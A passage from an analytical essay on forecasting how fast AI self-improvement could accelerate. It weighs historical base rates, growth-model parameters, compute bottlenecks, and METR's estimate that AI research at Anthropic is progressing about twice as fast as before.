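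| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 | They were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 | A message of more than about 1,400 words still went faster by ship |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets had been improving faster than planes |
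| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | The same | 351 | Planes had been getting faster for years but could not fly far enough |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which any material superconducts | 140 | Progress afterwards was about 14 times as fast as before |

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a sudden jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. They used a newly discovered source of energy, needed a critical mass of material to work at all, and were developed in a project that cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

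Some sudden jumps in a technology's record come from steady progress reaching a threshold. A plane that can cross only half the Atlantic doesn't count towards the record for the fastest crossing, so years of gradual improvement in speed appeared in the record all at once when planes could fly far enough. The first intercontinental missile caused a similar jump, and Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted it. A forecaster who expects a jump in AI should therefore say whether it would come from a new discovery or from steady progress reaching a threshold, since only the second kind gives much warning.

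Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity. On average, the chance of one in any given trend was about 1% per decade. These discontinuities accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the data. Grace concluded that large discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had a discontinuity of ten years or more, but two trends are too few to show much.

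### Weaknesses of the record

AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The 0.1% a year is an average across trends. Pooling all the years in the data lowers the rate to about 0.02% a year, even with smaller jumps included, because a few trends contribute thousands of years of poor early data.

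The choice of measure has a larger effect. Sixteen of the trends tracked a feature that was not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, and these averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. A forecaster can also find a jump by checking enough measures. If twenty independent measures each have a 1% chance of a large jump in a decade, there is an 18% chance that at least one will jump. Forecasters should therefore choose the measure in advance, and it should be one that developers are trying to improve.

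A technology's importance is a poor guide to whether it caused a sudden jump in progress. AI Impacts found no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived. The discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* adds the Haber process, which made artificial fertiliser possible, as another major advance without a discontinuity.

The size of a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it around 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, on a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The ship was also a commercial failure, and on many measures nobody built a larger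 one for about forty years. AI Impacts normally assumed linear or exponential trends, so its method would tend to find jumps in any process that was already accelerating, as AI research would be during a takeoff.

A more basic problem is that none of these technologies did the research that improved it. Since a takeoff can be rapid without a discontinuity, the study's finding about growth rates is more relevant than its count of discontinuities. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed fairly sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. The land speed record, for example, rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year until around the time jet-propelled cars appeared, and then by 164 miles per hour a year. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that large increases in the rate of progress are less unusual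 than a count of discontinuities alone would imply.

Even if progress speeds up, it may not stay fast. The record height for a structure rose from 5 to 13 metres over seven thousand years, and then the Egyptians raised it to 146.5 metres within about a century. After that, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

### Rival reference classes

Many sceptics compare AI with general-purpose technologies, which spread into most of the economy. Five examples are the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine, the computer and the internet. None of them transformed the economy within a few years of arriving, so the base rate is zero out of five. But a forecaster who starts with a probability of exactly zero can never raise it, whatever the evidence. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which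 gives one in seven, or 14%. With twenty such technologies, all of them slow, the answer would be one in 22, or about 5%, so a short list of slow cases rules out much less than the zero base rate suggests.

This class is also mostly evidence about how quickly a technology spreads. Electricity needed new wiring and factories, but a software intelligence explosion could take place in data centres that a company already owns. Slow adoption elsewhere would not necessarily prevent the explosion, though it would delay the effects on everyone else.

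The economist Robin Hanson makes a much broader comparison, using the growth of the whole world economy. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits curves to estimates of world output over two million years. In his preferred model, the economy doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting, and every 909 years once they farmed. Industry is bringing the doubling time down towards 6.3 years, but the transition is gradual, and the economy was still taking about 15 years to double when he wrote. Each period of growth was well over a hundred times as fast as the one before. If another transition brought a similar acceleration, the economy would double every one to three weeks.

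Hanson explained the argument for a general audience in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. Most inventions, including fire, writing and computers, did not change the basic rate of growth, and neither did any single technology between 1950 and 2003. The two great exceptions were the transitions to farming and industry, each of which took much less time than the economy had previously needed to double. If the next transition follows that pattern, it would take well under 15 years. Hanson thought machines as capable as people could cause it, because human labour is the main thing the economy is short of. His argument doesn't require the machines to improve themselves, and he considered an intelligence explosion unlikely any time soon. The growth record can therefore support a forecast of very fast economic change without supporting the claim that self-improving machines would cause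 it.

The data are thin. They consist mostly of population estimates before modern times, and they cover only two transitions, or three if one counts the earlier growth of animal brains. An alternative version of Hanson's model gives a next doubling time of between a few weeks and four years. When he fitted both versions only to data up to 1900, the alternative predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version predicted 22-fold because it put the transition to industry about forty years too late. Hanson concluded that the model is less reliable about timing than about growth rates. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he later expected the next transition within roughly a century.

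*A note on historical economic growth* points out that growth could have accelerated continuously, in which case there are no separate periods to count. Hanson's curves fit the data better than the simplest model of continuous acceleration, in which output becomes infinite in 2004, but other models of acceleration exist.

Even if the transitions are real, their base rate depends on whether one counts by years or by doublings of the economy. Two transitions in two million years give a chance of about 0.001% per decade. But by Hanson's count, the economy has doubled only about 26 times over that period, or 13 times per transition. If it now doubles every 15 years, the chance of another transition is about 5% per decade. Counting by doublings seems more sensible, because a larger economy has more people trying new things.

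| Reference class | Event counted | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' 38 trends | A large, clear jump on one chosen measure | About 1% per decade |
| The same trends | Such a jump on at least one of 20 independent measures | About 18% per decade |
| Five general-purpose technologies | Transformation of the economy within a few years | About 14% for each new technology |
| Hanson's transitions, counted by years | A change to much faster economic growth | About 0.001% per decade |
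| Hanson's transitions, counted by doublings | The same | About 5% per decade |

These events differ from one another, and none of them is exactly a rapid takeoff. A forecast that begins "once AI can do all AI research" should also start higher than one about the next decade, because it assumes that something unusual has already happened. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), recommends using several reference classes. If they agree, the answer is probably about right; otherwise, the forecaster needs to think further. The classes here clearly disagree. Leaving aside the count by years, a reader could reasonably start anywhere from 1% to nearly 20%, and it would be hard to justify a figure far outside that range from history alone.

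### Whether to trust comparisons at all

Hanson and Yudkowsky have disagreed about such comparisons for more than twenty years. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) argued that no past situation is similar enough to AI to give an outside view of when it will arrive, and that people tend to choose analogies after choosing their conclusions. Hanson answered in the same exchange that useful comparisons don't need such close similarity. There is even a reference class of predictions made by people who said that nothing similar had ever happened. This is a clever reply, but it is hard to see how anyone would count the members of that class fairly.

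Yudkowsky's complaint about how people choose analogies has held up better. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* he describes "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own. One critic had classed the singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson classed it with changes in economic growth, and so reached a very different forecast. *Multitudinous outside views* adds that the right class is often obvious only afterwards. It suggests that Hanson might compare AI with supposedly revolutionary technologies that had not yet attracted much investment. AI has since attracted enormous investment, so it no longer belongs to that class.

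The alternative is a causal model, which describes how one change would produce the next. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* reports that standard economic models typically predict explosive growth if AI can replace human labour well enough, because more machines produce more output, which pays for more machines. The same report describes an "ignorance perspective" for people who distrust such models. In this view, growth has sped up greatly over history for reasons nobody fully understands, so there is some chance it will do so again.

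Critics can also demand too much detail from a causal model. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi calls the expectation of smarter-than-human AI by 2030 baseless, on the grounds that nobody can specify the operations by which machines would build machines smarter than people. Häggström (2026) replies in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* that the same objection would rule out forecasting any new technology, because anyone who could specify an invention that fully would already be close to having it.

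Base rates deserve the most weight when many past cases resemble the new one about as closely as they resemble each other. Kahneman's curriculum teams come close to meeting this condition, but AI takeoff doesn't. Until people have measured the main inputs of a causal model, a forecaster should use both the model and base rates, and be suspicious if the model's answer is far from every plausible base rate.

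### The argument from default scepticism

Thorstad demanded extraordinary evidence for one strong claim about growth. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, applies the same standard to the whole outlook, which he divides into three claims: AI will soon automate most AI research and speed it up dramatically, superintelligence will quickly follow, and it will transform the world very soon after that. Together they imply that the largest and fastest transformation in human history will happen within a few years. Williams argues that such transformations are rare, so before looking at the specific evidence, we should expect this one not to happen.

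This argument is a reasonable starting point, but how extraordinary the forecast is depends on which past events it is compared with. It looks very improbable compared with ordinary inventions, and less so compared with the arrival of farming and industry. The argument also counts against some forecasts of slow takeoff, because even a takeoff that is slow by Christiano's test would be unprecedented.

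Williams limits his own scepticism in two ways. He knows of no decisive reason for doubt, so sceptics must accept that the forecasters they disagree with might be right, and he thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. He also thinks the best sceptical arguments challenge only the speed and scale of the change. Self-improvement may be slower than its proponents expect, superintelligence more uneven and the transformation more gradual, but AI could still be heading in the direction they describe. This second limit supports the general outlook more than it supports a forecast of rapid takeoff, because that forecast is a claim about speed.

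Sceptics and believers probably won't agree on their starting assumptions. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, expects that people never will, and values science because it can build up enough evidence to outweigh these differences. But science is slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and Cotra dates the scientific consensus to about eighty years later. If a takeoff lasted months, evidence strong enough to persuade nearly everyone might come too late to affect their response.

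## Checking whether the feedback loop would accelerate

Most current forecasts of a software intelligence explosion use a version of a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe whole economies. When applied to AI, the model assumes that better software enlarges the AI research workforce, but that each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the feedback loop with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the pair finish in a month and a half, and progress is accelerating. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress is slowing down. The threshold is four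 papers, twice as many as the first doubling took.

### The threshold

Let A stand for software quality, meaning the amount of research work that a fixed stock of chips can do, and let E stand for research effort. In the model,

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β),

where θ is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast; if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a workforce of constant size achieves half the percentage growth once the software is twice as good.

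When AI does all the research, E depends on A. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A, and

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β).

Progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β, which forecasters usually write as r = λ/β > 1. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. With β = 1, the numbers come out as follows:

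| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Thousandfold improvement if the first doubling takes one month | The same if it takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 6 months | 3 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 2.5 years | 15 years |

So r determines whether progress speeds up, but the starting pace matters at least as much for how long a takeoff lasts. With r at 0.7, progress slows from the start, yet if it begins at one doubling a month, the software still improves a thousandfold in two and a half years. Forethought puts the recent doubling time at about six months and guesses that full automation would shorten it to a month or two, because AI researchers would greatly outnumber today's human ones. A forecast that uses this guess gets much of its speed from the assumed starting pace rather than from the feedback loop.

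The value of r alone doesn't determine how much doubling times change. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last if β is set to 1, but 35% longer if λ is set to 1, as Forethought does. Many modellers think λ can't be above 1, since extra researchers get in each other's way. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last. Readers comparing papers should also check the notation, because Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β, which has the same threshold but usually a different value.

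### Estimates of the return to software research

The best data come from computer chess. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applies several statistical methods to several kinds of software. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises the results. It was published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, where all three researchers worked. For chess, they used data from Stockfish, an open-source program whose developers estimate how much playing strength each update adds. They converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is slightly below the threshold of 1 but not far enough below to rule out a value above it.

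For four other areas, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years, a single data point each, and measured effort by the number of people publishing. Its central estimates of the returns to research were 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (AI that learns by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. None was statistically significantly above 1, and the range for computer vision was 0.8 to 2.4. The vision figure is also based on the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the relevant quantity in the model is the power needed to run one. Epoch AI gave the chess result the most weight and did not consider the evidence for a software-only explosion strong. Its estimate for the whole American economy was only 0.25, so the returns to software research do seem unusually high.

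Forethought raised these figures by up to a factor of two because some improvements multiply each other's effects, such as a better training method and a faster way to run the trained system. It raised them by up to another factor of two to account for new abilities that measures of efficiency miss. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4. But researchers made all the past improvements while their supply of chips was growing quickly, so Eth and Davidson cut the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. The adjustments are reasonable in direction, but nobody has measured their size, and together they are larger than the gap between the original estimates and the threshold. Eth and Davidson's conclusion that an explosion is "at least decently likely" is about the strongest the numbers can support.

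Ho and Whitfill, two of the researchers who know this evidence best, have since criticised it. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), they estimated r for language models in two ways. Counting papers on language processing gave a value clearly above 1, but that count leaves out work in other fields that language models also rely on, such as a computer vision technique that helps to train deep networks. The second estimate used OpenAI's growth after late 2022. Each year, its computing power grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency across the field roughly tripled. Giving computing power two thirds of the weight, as its share of spending suggests, puts r at about 0.96. This method leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so the true value could be higher.

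The most thorough estimate from 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues), breaks the loop into three steps. It looks at how strongly software responds to research effort, how strongly AI capability responds to better software, and how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI. Multiplying the three responses gives the strength of the loop, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1.

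They use 1 for the return to research, since software efficiency and the main research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, and find that it rises by about 6.5 points when computing power or software efficiency grows 2.7-fold. Each point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15% (1 divided by 6.5) for the loop to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that each point actually raises it by 9%. The index rose by 16 points between Anthropic's model of February 2025, when AI gave engineers little clear benefit, and a 2026 model, and Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A gain of 9% per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points, while 15% would compound to more than ninefold.

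Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough but is getting stronger. They think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a gain in engineering produces a smaller gain in research as a whole, so the true figure is probably below 9%. The threshold is less certain, because one of the estimates of software progress they list is tenfold a year instead of threefold. If the tenfold estimate is used and everything else stays the same, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below their estimate of the actual gain. The conclusion that the loop isn't yet strong enough therefore depends partly on which published estimate a modeller chooses.

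Most of these models also treat better AI as a larger number of equally able researchers. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have had little effect on the world. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats efficiency and capability separately. In its model, greater efficiency gives more AI research per chip, while greater capability reduces the share of research tasks that only humans can do. The tasks depend on each other, so extra AI work on some can't fully make up for a shortage of human work on the rest. The model is more realistic, but it leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

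### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a software intelligence explosion by definition gets no new ones. How much this matters depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. Economists represent this with a constant-elasticity production function. If K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour and the two have equal weights, effective research effort is

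F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1. If K and L both start at 1, F is also 1. If K then stays at 1 while L grows without limit, the labour term vanishes and F approaches 1/(½) = 2, so unlimited AI labour would at most double research effort.

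People who make the bottleneck argument often treat any elasticity below 1 as enough to prevent an explosion. Mathematically they are right, because labour then has only a limited effect. But the limit may be very high:

| Elasticity σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 17 times | 512 times |
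| 1.0 | 32 times | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute is 0.5, a company that replaced thousands of researchers with millions would roughly double its research effort and gain little beyond that. At 0.9, its research effort would rise about 17-fold, which could produce a rapid takeoff even though the feedback loop would eventually stop.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff, wages, computing power and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing power becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily use it in place of staff will buy much more of it per employee, so the size of the company's response indicates the elasticity.

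The two versions of the model gave opposite results. In the basic version the elasticity was 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace computing power. In the other version, the input that matters is the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest models, and the elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

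The two versions disagree because the largest models grew faster than the price of computing power fell. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, as they would if it were a good substitute for researchers. But a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and companies kept paying for such experiments instead of replacing them with researchers. Which version is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

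The data are too weak to settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year, and they concede that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile, falling from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated chip prices differently. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but it is on the other side of the threshold. Still, at 0.89 and with equal weights, unlimited labour could raise research effort more than 300-fold, so the drop matters less to whether a takeoff would be rapid than to whether it could continue indefinitely.

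Ho and Whitfill used an elasticity of exactly 1, which lies between the two results, as a baseline. At that value, labour alone still helps, but r has to be multiplied by labour's share of research spending, about one third. That reduces their OpenAI estimate from 0.96 to 0.32 and brings all their other estimates below 1 as well.

Forethought has a good reply to part of this argument. Better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If a laptop could train a system as capable as GPT-3, which needed a large cluster of chips in 2020, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. The effective supply of experiments would then grow with A, and the original condition on r would apply again. OpenAI also predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power, so small experiments can sometimes replace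 large ones.

The reply works only if experiments of a fixed size remain informative. If researchers have to test ideas near the scale of their best systems, and a company uses each efficiency gain to build a more powerful system, it can't run more of these tests than before. Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that past software improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones. Some of the best new algorithms may therefore need more computing power than would be available during a software intelligence explosion.

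Hardware does not stay fixed in practice, because companies with better AI earn more and buy more chips. This slower feedback loop can accelerate even if progress from software alone would slow down. Evidence that r is below 1 with fixed hardware is therefore evidence against the fastest kind of takeoff, but much weaker evidence against one that lasts several years.

### The time each cycle takes

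In the growth model, every improvement feeds back into research immediately. A real company has to train a new system first, often for months. Forethought suggests that it could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, it could cut training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to improve the system. If each run were shorter than the last, the delays would shrink as the rest of the research sped up.

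Ord thinks the cycles would eventually stop getting shorter. If each cycle takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit into a year, and ability can't become infinite by any date, however large the gain from each cycle. In the path Ord considers most likely, progress accelerates while AI shortens the cycles, then continues at a fast but steady percentage rate, and finally levels off. This is a strong objection to models that predict infinite ability by a certain month, but a weak one to forecasts of rapid takeoff because, as Ord recognises, a constant tenfold speed-up would be enough for takeoff to be rapid.

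### Whether AI research can be measured well enough to automate

All these models assume that AI can do the research, which requires some way to tell good results from bad ones. Cindy Wu was one of the critics who raised this problem with Dwarkesh Patel after he argued for superintelligence by 2030. She objected that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that an AI can't game, and producing the data that make such measures possible. In her view, saying that AI will automate the data skips the hard part.

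Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that AI research already has good measures of progress. Developers can check how well a system predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He adds that learning methods tend to work outside the area they were invented for. Researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, for machine translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating images. So AI that was unusually good at machine learning research could produce systems that were better at nearly everything. Patel expects such AI to compress the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a single year.

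Patel concedes more about data. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better architectures did. Ho and Whitfill had written a year earlier that such a finding could make a software intelligence explosion less likely. Patel draws a different conclusion because the data improved mainly through better filtering and better methods for generating artificial text. Machine learning researchers can do both without being experts in other fields, so AIs doing this research might be able to as well.

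This is a fair answer to the claim that every advance needs new human expertise, but it doesn't show that the gains would continue. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering probably gives a one-off boost, though they expect AI could help design the exercises for later training. They also find it plausible that AI will speed up research on easily checked measures before it improves at vaguer tasks, such as judging which research questions are worth asking. In their model, this speedup can end when the parts of a system that AI can't improve start to limit its overall efficiency.

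The argument from measures mainly supports the premise that AI can do much of the research. Someone could accept the whole argument and still expect r to be 0.7. Patel's forecast of one year also requires an estimate of how quickly improvements would get harder to find. Good measures of progress would help people make that estimate, but they don't supply it.

### What to ask of a growth model

A reader can find out which parameter most affects a model's answer by changing the inputs one at a time. In the thousandfold example, raising r from 0.7 to 1.2 makes the takeoff about five times shorter, and cutting the first doubling from six months to one makes it six times shorter. A modeller who defends r at length but picks the starting pace in a sentence has therefore justified only one of two inputs that matter about equally. With a computing bottleneck, the answer may depend almost entirely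 on the elasticity.

How the modeller arrived at the value also matters. The chess estimate comes from a long record of tests, the estimates for other software come from single growth rates, and several of the adjustments for new abilities and fixed hardware are guesses. To get better evidence, Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much progress they make. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper method: asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Cunningham and colleagues also found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI researchers, although the companies could publish it.

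Even a well-measured parameter may not hold far outside the range of the data. Jones built the model for economies whose research workforce grows by a few per cent a year, and forecasters apply it to a workforce that grows a thousandfold within a few years. The model has no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it implies that a large enough workforce could finish all of it in five minutes. People also disagree about whether figures from human researchers apply to AI researchers. A participant in the discussion of *Evidence that would update me towards a software only fast takeoff* argued that the figures should apply fairly well early on, while AI researchers still work much like a large human staff, but may be of little use for the later stages.

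Ord shows that no measurement over a limited range can establish whether growth will eventually explode, because returns can rise or fall outside that range. For a forecast of rapid takeoff, it is more useful to ask how long r has to stay high. Suppose β is 1, the first doubling takes one month, and r starts at 1.2 but falls by 0.05 with every doubling. Over ten doublings, progress stops accelerating halfway through, and the tenth doubling takes as long as the first. The software still improves a thousandfold in about eight months, compared with six if r had stayed at 1.2. A forecast like this can still be roughly right if its estimate of r is moderately wrong, but not if its starting pace is six times too fast.

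Forecasts of slow takeoff need the same checks. Someone who expects computing power to hold AI research back has to argue that the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor is near 0.5, since a value slightly below 1 would still allow a large acceleration. They also have to explain why better software wouldn't reduce the computing power needed for experiments.

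## Weighing evidence that AI already speeds up AI research

If AI has already begun to speed up AI research, forecasters can try to measure the speed-up instead of guessing the starting pace for a growth model. A measurement can show that progress is faster than before, but showing that AI caused the change takes other evidence, and showing that the speed-up will last or grow takes still more. Readers should check the evidence for each step separately, because it is easy to let confidence in the measurement carry over to claims about its cause and about future progress.

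### What METR measured at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with a team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The scores covered unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to those models. METR therefore analysed Anthropic's scores without producing its own.

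METR's main analysis, which used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimated that Anthropic's progress after October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An index that rose by 10 points a year before that date and by 19 points a year afterwards, for example, would give the same ratio.

The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. That assumption matters because recent models solve the hardest tasks. If the index exaggerates the gap between hard tasks and very hard ones, recent models will seem to have improved faster than they did. Under other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1x, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9x, and most of the alternatives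 fitted the data about equally well.

METR got 1.4x when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so that mixing the companies' scores distorts the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, raises nearly the opposite possibility, that Anthropic might optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores. Outsiders can't tell which of these explanations is right.

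Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, a sceptic could argue that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old pace. Adding the unreleased models makes a lasting change in pace more plausible and raises the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

The measured speedup also depends on the baseline. METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for part of the time before late 2025. Suppose a company's index rose by 8 points a year in a slow earlier period and by 12 in its best one, and now rises by 16. The current pace is 2 times the slow rate but only 1.33 times the best one. Anthropic's safety policy uses the more demanding baseline, the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much.

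METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. Most of the team agreed with the central figure, and they also relied on evidence beyond the index. The restriction to well-specified tasks matters because open-ended research includes deciding which question to ask, whereas in a benchmark with a clear answer the question has already been chosen. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, with the best models scoring close to the maximum. METR's next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), raises the same worry in its full title, which adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

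### What outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. METR still had the right to say where its findings depended on redacted material.

| Step | What outsiders can examine | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement: progress is about twice as fast | The published index estimates, the alternative analyses and the scores of released models | The scores of unreleased models, and key intermediate measures |
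| Cause: AI is responsible for most of the change | The stated guess of about 80%, and some remarks by staff | Estimates of algorithmic progress, and METR's main reasons for the guess |
| Projection: the acceleration could continue | Later models, once Anthropic releases them | Details of bottlenecks, and Anthropic's forecasts for future models |

From the public evidence, outsiders can debate the 1.9x figure in some detail but can say very little about the 80% figure. The analysis of bottlenecks, which takeoff forecasters need most, has the least public evidence behind it.

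METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure what to make of it. Some readers go further than this and treat the redacted evidence as a stronger case that METR wasn't allowed to make, which is roughly how Mowshowitz reads the report. Given METR's description, a reader should give some weight to its having seen more, but shouldn't assume that the redacted evidence is conclusive.

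The interests of both organisations also matter. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies if it criticised redactions. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press), and investors may like fast progress. But its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down, and a high estimate brings the company closer to a threshold in its own safety policy. These interests don't all favour the same result, so it's hard to say which way they would bias it.

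The result surprised people who might have been expected to welcome it as confirmation. Mowshowitz says that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Their surprise makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out an error in the index.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

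METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. That counts against the suggestion in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* that Mythos Preview's jump might have come from an unusually large amount of compute, after which progress would slow again. But AI isn't the only remaining explanation. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

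Another researcher described how AI could have this effect. Brinsa reports that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, whereas with AI they try far more. This mechanism is plausible, but the description doesn't show how much of the change it explains, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on that question.

The 80% applies to the increase in pace, not to the whole pace. At 1.9x, the increase over the old rate is 0.9, so the pace that AI alone would produce is

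1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72x.

If the 1.4x figure is right, the same calculation gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 1.32x. The table adds the ends of METR's range and a reader who thinks AI explains only half of the increase:

| Estimated pace | AI explains 50% of the increase | AI explains 80% |
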